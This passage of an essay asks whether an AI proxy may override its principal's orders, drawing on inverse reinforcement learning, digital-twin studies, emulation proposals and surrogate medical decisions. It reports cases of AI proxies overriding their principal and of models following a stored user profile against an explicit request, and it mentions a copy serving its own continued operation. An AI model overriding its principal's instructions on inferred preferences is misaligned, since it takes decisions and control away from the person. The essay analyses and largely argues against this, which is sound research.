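Milli and colleagues tested robots that had the wrong list of features. In their simulations, the human chose among 10 actions and cared about 10 features, the feature values and her weights were random, and β was 2. Robots that lacked some of the features could have a negative autonomy advantage, which means their humans would have been better off with blind obedience. These robots were also less obedient than a robot with the correct list. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than the correct robot, and in the long run they still reached the full advantage.

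A proxy that infers preferences can carry out an order only if some weighting of the features in its model would make that order the best choice. Suppose the only feature is the amount sold. If Ana likes selling, selling everything is best, and if she dislikes it, selling nothing is. No weight makes "sell half" the single best option, so the proxy would treat that order as a mistake every time she gave it. But she may sensibly want to limit her regret whichever way the market goes, and the model has no feature for that. Adding features gives the proxy more ways to make sense of an order, so fewer orders look like mistakes.

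The proxy can't easily detect this failure. As it collects more orders that it can't explain, it may conclude that Ana is erratic, in which case the theory supports overriding her. Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few when unsure.

A long list doesn't solve the problem if the person's behaviour never covers part of it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The teacher keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. Ordinary methods treat that neglect as evidence of the teacher's preferences, and so produce a misleading estimate of how much the distance to the person matters. Merker and colleagues instead have the robot discard what it learnt about neglected features, keep the rest, and ask the teacher about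 the gaps. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

Their method still needs a list of candidate features, so it can't discover a concern that nobody listed. If Ana is selling tonight because her brother has asked her for a loan, the model may have no feature for that. And even if the model includes cash as a feature, her past trades can't reliably show how much she would value emergency cash if she has never needed it.

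### A robot that trusts the first order

Milli and colleagues compared the ideal robot with a simpler one that uses maximum likelihood. The simpler robot ignores any prior beliefs about the human and picks the weights that make her orders so far most probable. (The designer has to cap the size of the weights, or there is no single best fit.) After one order, those weights make that order the best choice, so the robot obeys unless no weights could justify the order, as with "sell half" in the one-feature model. No other robot that infers preferences is more obedient to a first order. As orders accumulate, this robot too begins to override them.

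In the example with two kinds of Ana, this robot sells after the first "sell", even if everything known about her beforehand suggested she was a saver. It does so whether or not the designer set β correctly, because an Ana who needs cash is more likely to have given the order at any finite β. The Bayesian proxy with a prior of 80%, by contrast, obeys at β = 1 and overrides at β = 2. In general, the likelihood depends only on θ divided by β, so a wrong β scales all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact, that an expert whose randomness differs from what the learner assumes looks like one with a rescaled reward.

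In exchange, the simpler robot discards prior knowledge, even when it is correct. With an accurate prior of 90%, it would give up the 0.04 that the Bayesian proxy gained. That loss seems small enough to accept when the designer can't measure β for each user, and most designers can't. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods require the designer to choose β by hand, and a poor choice can bias what the system learns or lose part of the signal.

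Another approach, proposed in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is to vary β so that choices that probably reflect a cognitive bias count for less. The paper deals with language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, where standard methods use one fixed β for every choice. For Ana, a message sent during a crash would get less weight than one sent on a quiet Sunday. That weighting may well be accurate, but whoever sets it decides when her instructions count, and a proxy that has judged that she is panicking can more easily ignore her.

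The maximum-likelihood robot can also help detect a bad model. It should obey nearly every first order, so frequent disobedience suggests that the model is missing features. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had received. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it began acting on its own inferences. Otherwise, it kept obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

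A real proxy could run a similar check, since ten orders are easy to collect. But the check only finds omissions that affect those ten orders. If Ana gave all of them in a rising market, the check would not detect a missing feature that matters only in a crash. The simulations avoid this problem because they draw every round from the same distribution. A cautious designer would repeat the check whenever conditions change and have the proxy obey orders until it passes again.

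### Values that stay fixed

Both the cooperative game and Milli and colleagues' model assume that θ never changes. If it does change, more data can make the proxy worse. Suppose Ana had a child last year and now wants safety more than growth. Four years of earlier choices would make the proxy very confident that she is a saver who likes risk. Her new orders would look like mistakes, because a proxy that assumes fixed values can't tell a change of mind from a mistake.

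In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a milder case, in which a person's values are fixed but she is still finding out what they are, as when someone tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. They assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn her best action by copying what she did last. But no method can reliably recover how much she values the other options, because once she settles on one, she gives no further information about the rest. A proxy that knows Ana's favourite choice in ordinary times may therefore be unable to rank her remaining options once that choice is gone.

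### The value of being obeyed

The model also scores only what happens to the shares. If Ana is a saver and the proxy holds, she gets 2 whether it followed her order or ignored it. Many people would disagree with that scoring, and economists have tested this.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, let some participants choose between two projects and set the effort that determined the chance of success. These participants could delegate the decision to a partner, and they stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner to do so. At that minimum, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive, and each amounted to a lottery with known prizes. When the participants later priced the same lotteries without any mention of who had made the decision, they valued the ones that came from delegating 16.7% more highly on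 average, so they had been giving up money to keep the decision. The effect grew with the stakes and was larger when the partner's interests were closer to their own, which suggests that aligning a proxy better would not remove it.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports similar experiments in France and Japan, which compared independence from other people, power, and self-reliance as possible motives. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. None of these experiments involved software, but *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible pattern among 289 American adults asked about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Participants often said, in their own words, that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision.

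In Ana's example, with a prior of 90%, overriding her when she says "sell" gains about 0.2 in expected worth. If being obeyed is itself worth 0.2 to her, a tenth of what is at stake, the gain disappears and the threshold rises from 88% to just over 90%. A preference for being in charge therefore makes some overrides not worth it, but a sufficiently confident proxy would still override her. For that reason, someone who thinks the decision belongs to Ana will object to treating her authority as one more quantity to weigh.

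### Learning from instructions since 2025

Recent systems go much further than Milli and colleagues in treating words as evidence, but most don't use that evidence to overrule anyone. In Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues' *QuickLAP* (2025), a driver nudges the wheel of a semi-autonomous car and says "Stay away from the cones!" The nudge is precise, but it could also mean that the driver wants to change lanes. The remark explains the reason but not how far away to stay. One language model identifies the features that the remark concerns, and another estimates how much the driver's preferences differ from the car's current settings and attaches a confidence level to that estimate. A vague "Stay away!" produces a smaller change. *QuickLAP* cut the error in the learnt preferences by more than 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining the two signals by simple rules. *Masked IRL* (2025)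 similarly uses demonstrations to clarify ambiguous instructions.

In QuickLAP the driver's correction takes effect at once, and the inference guides how the car drives afterwards. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, build the same priority into a personal agent. When asked for a cappuccino, the agent orders from the coffee service its user has liked most often, unless the user names another. Gan and colleagues prove that, given enough feedback, choosing by these learnt habits beats leaving the choice to a language model, even if the habits are somewhat out of date, as long as they are less wrong than the model's guesses. The success of such systems is good evidence for using inference where the principal has said nothing, but not for using it to override what she has just said.

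Language models sometimes follow a stored preference against a current request. In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) gave three models rewriting tasks and a profile of the user's usual tastes. Some tasks had a requirement that contradicted the profile. Of the 576 responses to these tasks, 524 met the request, and 21 broke a requirement while following the profile. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 19 of the 21 (9.9% of its responses), Gemini 3.5 Flash produced two, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced none. In one task, the DeepSeek model was asked to quote two speakers exactly but turned their words into indirect speech. In all 21 cases, the same model had met the requirements when it had no profile. Nothing suggests that the models overrode the requests because they estimated that the user had made a mistake, which is the only reason for overriding that Milli and colleagues' argument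 supports.

A proxy that runs on a language model may not be able to make that estimate well. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports that language models do not reliably update their beliefs about what a user values. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models from 2025 on building instructions from two speakers. One speaker left out details only when the context supplied them, and the other left them out carelessly. The models gave lower confidence ratings when they had to guess what the careless speaker meant, so they had detected the difference. But they did not act on this difference when they could ask questions for a small fee. Some asked too often regardless of the speaker, and others kept guessing.

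Further training can make a language model's choices match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. But *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that many different beliefs lead to the same choice, so matching choices do not prove that the model has the right beliefs. In Ana's example, a proxy that is 60% sure she is a saver and one that is 85% sure would both obey her at β = 1, so a test of their behaviour could not tell them apart. If Ana became more erratic and β rose to 2, one would still obey and the other would override her.

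## Imitating a person, and how accurate the imitations are

A proxy can imitate its principal by predicting what the principal would do and doing the same, mistakes included, without working out what the principal values. This can lead to different actions from serving the principal's values. If a man buys cigarettes every morning but tells his wife every evening that he wants to stop, a proxy that imitates him accurately would buy the cigarettes, while one that follows a model of his values might not.

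Some mistakes are easy to remove from a copy. In the simple model of the last section, if Ana is a saver, she orders a sale by mistake 12% of the time. A copy that reproduced her behaviour exactly would make that mistake just as often, but one that always took her most probable action would never make it. Choosing the most probable action doesn't help with habits, though, because the smoker's most probable action is to buy cigarettes. It also doesn't help with inexperience. Ana's records include her first years as an investor, and as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, people who are still learning can act far from optimally.

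Inferring a person's values can work better than copying their behaviour. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, found that their method could recover an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent pursued them badly, and could then produce plans that served those preferences better than the agent's own behaviour had. Researchers can check a result like this only if they know the agent's true preferences, and nobody knows the smoker's. The model will infer that he wants to stop if its designer treats his purchases as lapses, or that he likes smoking if the designer treats his evening remarks as a way of keeping the peace.

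Imitation avoids that choice. A prediction that he will buy a packet tomorrow can be checked tomorrow, whereas a claim about what he really wants may never be tested. This is a considerable advantage for anyone deciding how far to trust a proxy.

It also means that accurate imitation gives a proxy no reason to override a current order. A perfect copy of Ana as she is tonight would also sell everything. A copy could disagree with her only if it were based on Ana on a calmer day, or on an improved version of her.

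### The Guardian Angel proposal

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) makes the fullest case for a proxy that emulates one person. A guardian angel would be a language model with its user's personality, values and preferences instead of the general assistant personality of ChatGPT or Claude. In Gwern's view, these traits make someone who they are more than their memories or body do. If the model captures them, its user can trust it as much as they trust themselves.

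Training would start with the person's archive of emails, chat logs and notes. Gwern planned a first prototype for the summer of 2026, with Gwern as the principal and about a gigabyte of text as training data, including more than a million chat-room messages.

After that, the model would keep learning. Most commercial models have frozen weights, so a correction works only while its text is still in the model's context. Gwern would use dynamic evaluation, an older technique that trains the model on each new piece of text as it arrives. A correction then changes the weights and carries over to later tasks. Gwern estimates that this costs more than three times as much as ordinary use.

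When the model is unsure, the system would ask the user. One way to measure the model's uncertainty is to run several differently trained copies and compare their answers. If they disagree about whether the user would accept an invitation, for example, the system would ask and then train on the reply. It would ask often at first, but eventually only a few hard questions a day.

Corrections can teach a copy how to act in situations that its archive doesn't cover. A copy trained only on an archive learns what its principal did in the situations the principal faced. If it buys something slightly riskier than Ana would have bought, it may then face a situation she was never in, where the archive gives less guidance and its next departure from her behaviour is likely to be larger. Gwern cites DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and has the expert supply the right action in the situations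 the learner reaches. The mathematical guarantees for such methods limit how far the learner falls short of the best imitation its model can represent, but even that imitation may be poor.

### Does emulation solve the principal-agent problem?

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for another person has aims or information of their own. For example, an estate agent on commission may prefer a quick sale to a good price. Gwern claims that emulation "weakly solves" this problem by making the agent as similar as possible to the principal. The claim covers only individuals and their proxies, and Gwern concedes that guardian angels cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment.

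Emulation would remove one source of conflict. Developers choose an ordinary assistant's personality, and Gwern argues that they profit from holding users' attention and eventually from replacing those users. A model trained only on Ana's preferences would at least not start out with the developer's preferences.

People with the same values can still have conflicting interests. If Ana hired her identical twin to sell her house on commission, the twin could share all her tastes and still want the commission. A model that copied Ana's wish for security would have to apply it to Ana's security, not to its own continued operation. If it copied the wish without that distinction, it would make the same mistake that could leave Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot wanting coffee for itself. Imitation doesn't determine whom the model should serve, so the designer has to specify that.

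Emulation also makes loyalty depend on accuracy. A human broker who misjudges Ana's taste for risk can still be loyal to her and follow her orders. But if a copy's only guide is its likeness to Ana, every error in the likeness gives it an aim she doesn't have.

A guardian angel should also improve on its principal, producing the kind of work they would have produced "but with higher quality". Gwern hopes to write a hundred times as much without the work getting worse. The plan is to tune the prototype by how well it predicts recent comments that were not in its training data. A model does best on that test by reproducing what its principal wrote, including the weak arguments, so the improvement has to come from something other than this tuning.

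Some of the improvement could come from effort. A model can check every reference in an essay, which the principal would approve of but may not have the patience to do. Some could come from seeking the principal's approval, since Gwern would also track how often the principal endorses a draft and how much they edit it. But a system that aims at endorsement is learning preferences, with all the difficulties described in the last section, and is no longer just imitating. Any other improvement would depend on the general standard of quality the underlying model has learned, which may differ from the principal's. An improved Ana might well keep her shares tonight, but that forecast would come from somebody's idea of an improvement rather than from imitating her.

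The proposal leaves authority with the principal. When people disagree about what is good, Gwern's advice is "you just ask your principal!" Ana already answered in her message tonight, so even this ambitious case for emulation doesn't support keeping her shares against her order.

The essay reports no results from the prototype. Gwern found that GPT-3 imitated Gwern's writing better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro, a far more capable model from 2026, and blames the decline on the training that turns language models into assistants.

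### Sounding like someone

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested whether a chatbot could pass for a member of their own team. They built it from ten years of that person's personal messages. The team member's friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden players about a task, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and guessed which one was the real person. When the chatbot played against the real person, they chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When it played against a friend doing an impression, they chose the chatbot in 7 of 10. Neither result differs statistically from chance, but with so few rounds only a large difference would have shown up.

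In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Wellyanto and colleagues simulated a volunteer using the volunteer's archive of private messages. The simulations were far more convincing to strangers than to people who knew the volunteer. Fine-tuning better captured the volunteer's everyday style, while methods that searched the archive or kept a memory did better on personal opinions and preferences. A designer can therefore make a proxy sound more like its principal without making it choose more like them, and the familiar style may lead people to trust its choices too much.

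### Predicting a person's answers

To study choices, researchers usually build a digital twin, a language model that reads a large file about one person and answers new questions as that person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) based their twins on two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A startup based on this work has since raised $100 million, but the data are not public.

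Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, released a public dataset for the same purpose. They had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, which took 2.4 hours on average. They kept 88 of the questions out of the twins' files and later put those questions to the participants again. For most questions they scored a prediction by its distance from the person's answer:

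accuracy = 1 − |predicted − actual| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins averaged 71.7% and people's own repeat answers averaged 81.7%, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as the repeat answers. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is already 72% of the repeat answers' accuracy.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, since published in *Science Advances*. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They also tested how much the personal file helped.

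| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation measures whether, on a given question, people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The full file raised the correlation to only about 0.2. Using the full file instead of 14 facts such as age, income and political party made no significant difference to accuracy, and using no personal information at all was only slightly less accurate.

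### How both results can be true

Suppose four people rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to hold their shares through a crash. The table compares three ways of predicting their answers. The last is asking them again two weeks later.

| Person | Answer | Predict 4 for everyone | Twin | Own answer two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
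| Dev | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Correlation | | none | 0.50 | 0.71 |

All three are off by half a point on average, so they have the same accuracy. Predicting 4 for everyone uses no information about any individual, yet its accuracy is 100% of people's consistency with themselves. Only the correlation shows that these predictions don't distinguish Ana from Dev.

Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while their digital twins predict 3 and 5. The twins get the order right, but each prediction is still off by one point. The right order could help a company that wants to know which customer is more likely to buy. But a proxy has to predict what its one principal would choose, and it can't do that just from the fact that she is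 more cautious than someone else.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found the same pattern in the real data. They predicted each participant's answer using the other participants' average answer to the same question. On their reconstruction of Toubia and colleagues' test, the average reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The average also beat the language model in three other datasets.

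They then worked out what the twins were missing by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular response to that question + noise

Some people have a general tendency to give higher answers than others to almost everything. People also have particular responses, such as liking jazz more than most people do or coriander less. The participants had answered some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could separate these lasting differences from noise. Noise accounted for 39% of the variation in how people departed from the average answer, general tendency for 6% and particular responses for 55%. The twins recovered about a tenth of the particular responses, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

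The twins' predictions did reflect some differences between individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants, the weak link between predictions and answers almost disappeared. The twins also did much better on ten questions about support for public policies than on other topics, perhaps because their files included related facts such as political party.

Newer models are not much more accurate. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the original test with several models, including some from 2026. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which may imitate people more accurately from the same files. There is some room for improvement, because a simple regression that also learnt from other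 participants' answers explained two to three times as much of the variation between people as the language model did. The regression still left most of that variation unexplained.

Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning made twins worse at predicting particular responses, even where it made their answers vary more, as people's do. But those models were trained on many people's answers at once, whereas the Guardian Angel proposal would give each person a separate model, with that person's archive and regular corrections. People's own earlier answers did help with prediction, which supports the proposal's plan to have the model ask questions and keep the replies. It is still unclear how well this would work for decisions unlike any the principal has made before.

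### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which the twins differed from the people they represented:

- Insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the actual person.
- Stereotyping. Twins with the full file answered much like twins that had only the demographic facts.
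- Representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias. The twins were more trusting of other people than their humans were, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- Hyper-rationality. The twins had factual knowledge that their humans lacked, and made fewer of the usual errors of reasoning.

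The first of these problems can be hidden by a good average score. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that many models' predictions of personality stayed close to what is typical of the population or of the model itself, and it warns that a low average error is not evidence of individualised behaviour. A proxy with this problem keeps making other people's choices for a principal who is far from the average, though a principal close to the average may never notice.

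Hyper-rationality matters most when a proxy overrides its principal's instructions. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine that prevents a flu but has a 5% chance of killing the patient, when the flu kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. Among the models for which Zhang and Ma give figures, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

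A model with this bias will tend to predict that Ana would keep her shares, whether or not she would, because selling in a panic is a well-known mistake. The proxy will then treat her order to sell as a slip. It would seem to have evidence of Ana's considered wishes, but the model would only be predicting the choice of someone calmer and better at arithmetic than she is.

### Predicting a change of mind

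The twin studies mostly test predictions of what someone thinks, but a proxy in a crash has to predict how new events will change its principal's opinions. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested these two kinds of prediction separately. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where), asking each person 8 to 20 questions. In a separate questionnaire, they said how their opinions would change if circumstances did.

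In the first task, a language model read the interview and inferred the person's present beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more favourable to cameras. In the second, it predicted how they would respond to a new fact, for example that the police would keep footage for only two days and check it only after a problem. A predicted change counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale.

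| | Present beliefs | Response to a new fact |
|---|---|---|
| People's own consistency after two weeks | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The best system fell about 7 points short of people's own consistency on present beliefs and about 17 points short on responses to new facts. The consistency figures come from only 13 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

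Personal information helped much more here than it did in Peng and colleagues' studies. GPT-4o predicted 39.8% of the responses to new facts when it had only demographic facts, and 63.1% when it had the person's own interview and survey answers. It predicted 39.3% with another person's interview on the same topic, and 44.6% with the same person's interview on a different topic. So the model was using information specific to the person, but most of the benefit did not carry over to another topic. An interview about Ana's pension may help a proxy predict her views on pensions but help little in predicting anything else.

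Longer interviews did not reliably improve predictions. Predictions of present beliefs improved by about 5 points from the shortest interviews to the full ones, but that gain could be due to chance. Predictions of how people would respond to new facts changed by no more than a point. On the surveillance and healthcare questions, longer interviews made a model more confident in its wrong predictions. Removing the few answers that revealed a person's main reasons harmed predictions more than replacing later, less informative answers with unrelated text.

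The models' most common error was failing to detect that a person had changed their mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether someone's opinion would change, but 89% of the time about the direction of change. A proxy with this weakness would predict that Ana would keep the attitude to risk she described in a calm year.

### Could any of these proxies justify an override?

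An accuracy of 0.75 is based on the average distance between the twin's answers and the person's, so it doesn't mean a 75% chance of being right. Random answers score 0.63. The correlation gives a better idea of how sure a proxy could be. Suppose half of all investors would, on reflection, want to hold and half would want to sell. If a twin forecasts "hold" for half of them, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with what they would want, it is right (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60%, of the time. In the simple model of the last section, the proxy had to be more than 88% sure that Ana was a saver before it overrode her, and her order to sell would lower its confidence from 60% to 17%.

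Even Ana's own earlier answer might not predict her current one accurately enough. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, people's departures from the average correlated at 0.61 with their departures about four weeks earlier, or 81% by the same conversion. These figures are rough because the surveys mostly used scales and some decisions are much easier to predict than others.

A proxy could be more than 88% accurate without knowing anything about Ana if nearly everyone wanted the same thing. If 950 of 1,000 investors are savers and 50 need cash, the error rates from the last section imply that about 113 savers order a sale by mistake and 44 of those who need cash order one correctly. A proxy that is 95% sure that each investor is a saver overrides all 157 orders. It is right about the 113 savers, but it fails everyone who needs cash. A model that stays close to the average serves unusual people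 like these worst. They may also have lower incomes, and Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for lower-income people.

The proxy's own confidence can't settle the matter either. Li and colleagues found cases in which more information made a model more confident in a wrong answer. Gwern's method of comparing several copies would catch some errors, but copies of one model are likely to share its biases. If they all portray Ana as calmer than she is, they will all predict that she would hold, and the system won't ask her.

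A track record with one principal would be better evidence. The proxy could record a forecast before each of Ana's decisions, then check whether it predicted her choice better than a guess at what most people would choose. Gwern also wants to judge a guardian angel by its long-term record with its own user rather than by public benchmarks. If the forecasts regularly beat the generic guess, Ana would have some reason to let the proxy act for her where she has given no instruction and a mistake would do little harm. The proxy could build a useful record on email replies within weeks, but market crashes are too rare for that.

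## Predicting a choice and having authority to make it

The models in the last section were not accurate enough to justify overriding anyone, but later ones may be. Suppose Ana's proxy had a model that always gave the answer she would give. A simple argument for acting on it without asking her is that respecting people means doing what they would choose, so a proxy that follows the model respects Ana.

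The argument is valid, but its first premise assumes that a choice is only information about what someone wants, and its second assumes that there is one definite thing Ana would choose. Medical ethicists have examined both assumptions closely, because doctors often have to treat patients who can't say what they want.

### A forecast of consent

Some choices change what people are allowed or obliged to do. When a patient consents to an operation, the surgeon gains permission to perform it. When Ana promises to lend a friend her car, she takes on an obligation. Predicting a choice has neither effect. Even if the friend knows that Ana would promise the car if asked, she has no obligation to lend it until she makes the promise. Similarly, officials with a perfect model of every voter couldn't hold an election by filling in the ballots themselves.

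A choice is therefore both evidence of what someone wants and an exercise of their authority. Better evidence could replace the choice as evidence, but not as an exercise of authority. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, take this distinction from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who applied it to advance directives, which state how doctors should treat people if they lose capacity. Buchanan and Brock called these directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who signs one is making a decision, as they would by signing a contract, as well as giving others evidence of what they want.

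A defender of the argument could reply that a perfect model gives Ana all the control that matters. If she had wanted something else, the model would have predicted that instead, so the outcome still depends on her will. This seems right for small matters. Borrowing a neighbour's ladder while she is out is at most a little rude if she would certainly say yes. But a surgeon who operates on a sleeping patient, knowing that he would agree in the morning, still operates without consent. The patient could reasonably complain about that even if he was glad of the result.

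Counting forecasts as consent would also create a practical problem. Whoever ran the model could answer any complaint by saying that the person would have agreed, and could treat the person's own protest as just more behavior to explain with the model.

A forecast of someone's choice can still justify acting when that person cannot answer. Doctors operate on unconscious accident victims because they assume the victims would want to live. Someone has to decide, and that assumption is the best guide available. The justification ends if the patient wakes up and refuses treatment, however confident the doctors were in their forecast.

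### Substituted judgment

In many countries, the surrogate who decides for an incapacitated patient, usually a relative, must use substituted judgment. This is also the preferred standard for managing property under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) divide the standard into a counterfactual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if they had capacity. The moral claim is that the right decision is the one the patient would make.

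Even a perfect model would help only with predicting what the person would choose. Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the moral claim that it should settle the decision, for instance because they think the family's well-being should count too.

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of priority for these decisions. What the patient said earlier comes first, then what they would presumably prefer, and last their best interests. This order is close to Whitton and Frolik's scale.

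Funer and Hempeler rank a person's explicit statement above a predictor's output, which can only be a presumed preference. They argue that the statement is more direct evidence of what the person wants, and that it is also an act of self-determination. A perfect predictor would remove only the first reason.

### How often surrogates are wrong

Interest in predictors began with evidence that families often guess wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in hypothetical situations where they could no longer decide. Their surrogates separately predicted their answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, and the surrogates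 were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin appointed by default.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives similar figures, with a median accuracy of 71% and half of the results between 64% and 75%. The two reviews differ on whether discussing the patient's wishes helps. Shalowitz and colleagues report that surrogates who had done so were no more accurate, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites similar findings about couples. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier conversations were associated with clearly better predictions.

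As with the digital twins, high agreement may show only that most people want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* put stroke scenarios to 200 patients and their surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of the surrogates predicted it. With those proportions, the answers would have matched 95.1% of the time even if each surrogate had been paired with a random patient. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that people actually achieve:

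kappa = (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1) ≈ 0.18

A perfect score would be 1. This was the best result of the four scenarios, and in the worst, kappa was slightly below zero.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a general rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios they could compare, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.) On average, knowing the patient gave the surrogates no advantage over the rule. But in one national survey that the rule drew on, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and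 following the rule would mean refusing treatment for the other 25% as well.

All these studies measure how well surrogates predict answers to a questionnaire. At the bedside, some surrogates aren't trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

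### Predicting from other people's preferences

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. People would answer a large survey about what treatment they would want in various situations, which would also collect facts such as their age, sex, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

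Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler saw three ways to use the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family, serve as a "weak default" that applied unless the surrogate objected, or serve as a "strong default" that applied unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. The prediction would be equally accurate in each case, but its authority would differ greatly. A later proposal would have let an algorithm decide for patients with no legally authorised surrogate.

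*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people. If a car accident left them unable to decide, 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor and 15.2% would not. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates also supported the idea, although a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should control how decisions are made. The survey is a good argument for offering people a predictor, but it doesn't amount to consent from people who did not take part, especially those who would have said no.

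### Correlations and reasons

The main objection to Rid and Wendler's predictor was that it used the wrong kind of evidence. Some critics held that a decision made for a patient should rest only on considerations that the patient did or would have taken into account. Suppose a patient refuses life support because she dreads dependence. A predictor could correctly infer her choice from the fact that other women her age tend to refuse it, but that fact is not her reason for refusing.

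Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines that people who order Chinese takeaways and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. A model could then use a patient's takeaways and films to predict, perhaps correctly, that she would refuse it too. But nobody could explain the decision to her family in terms of anything she cared about.

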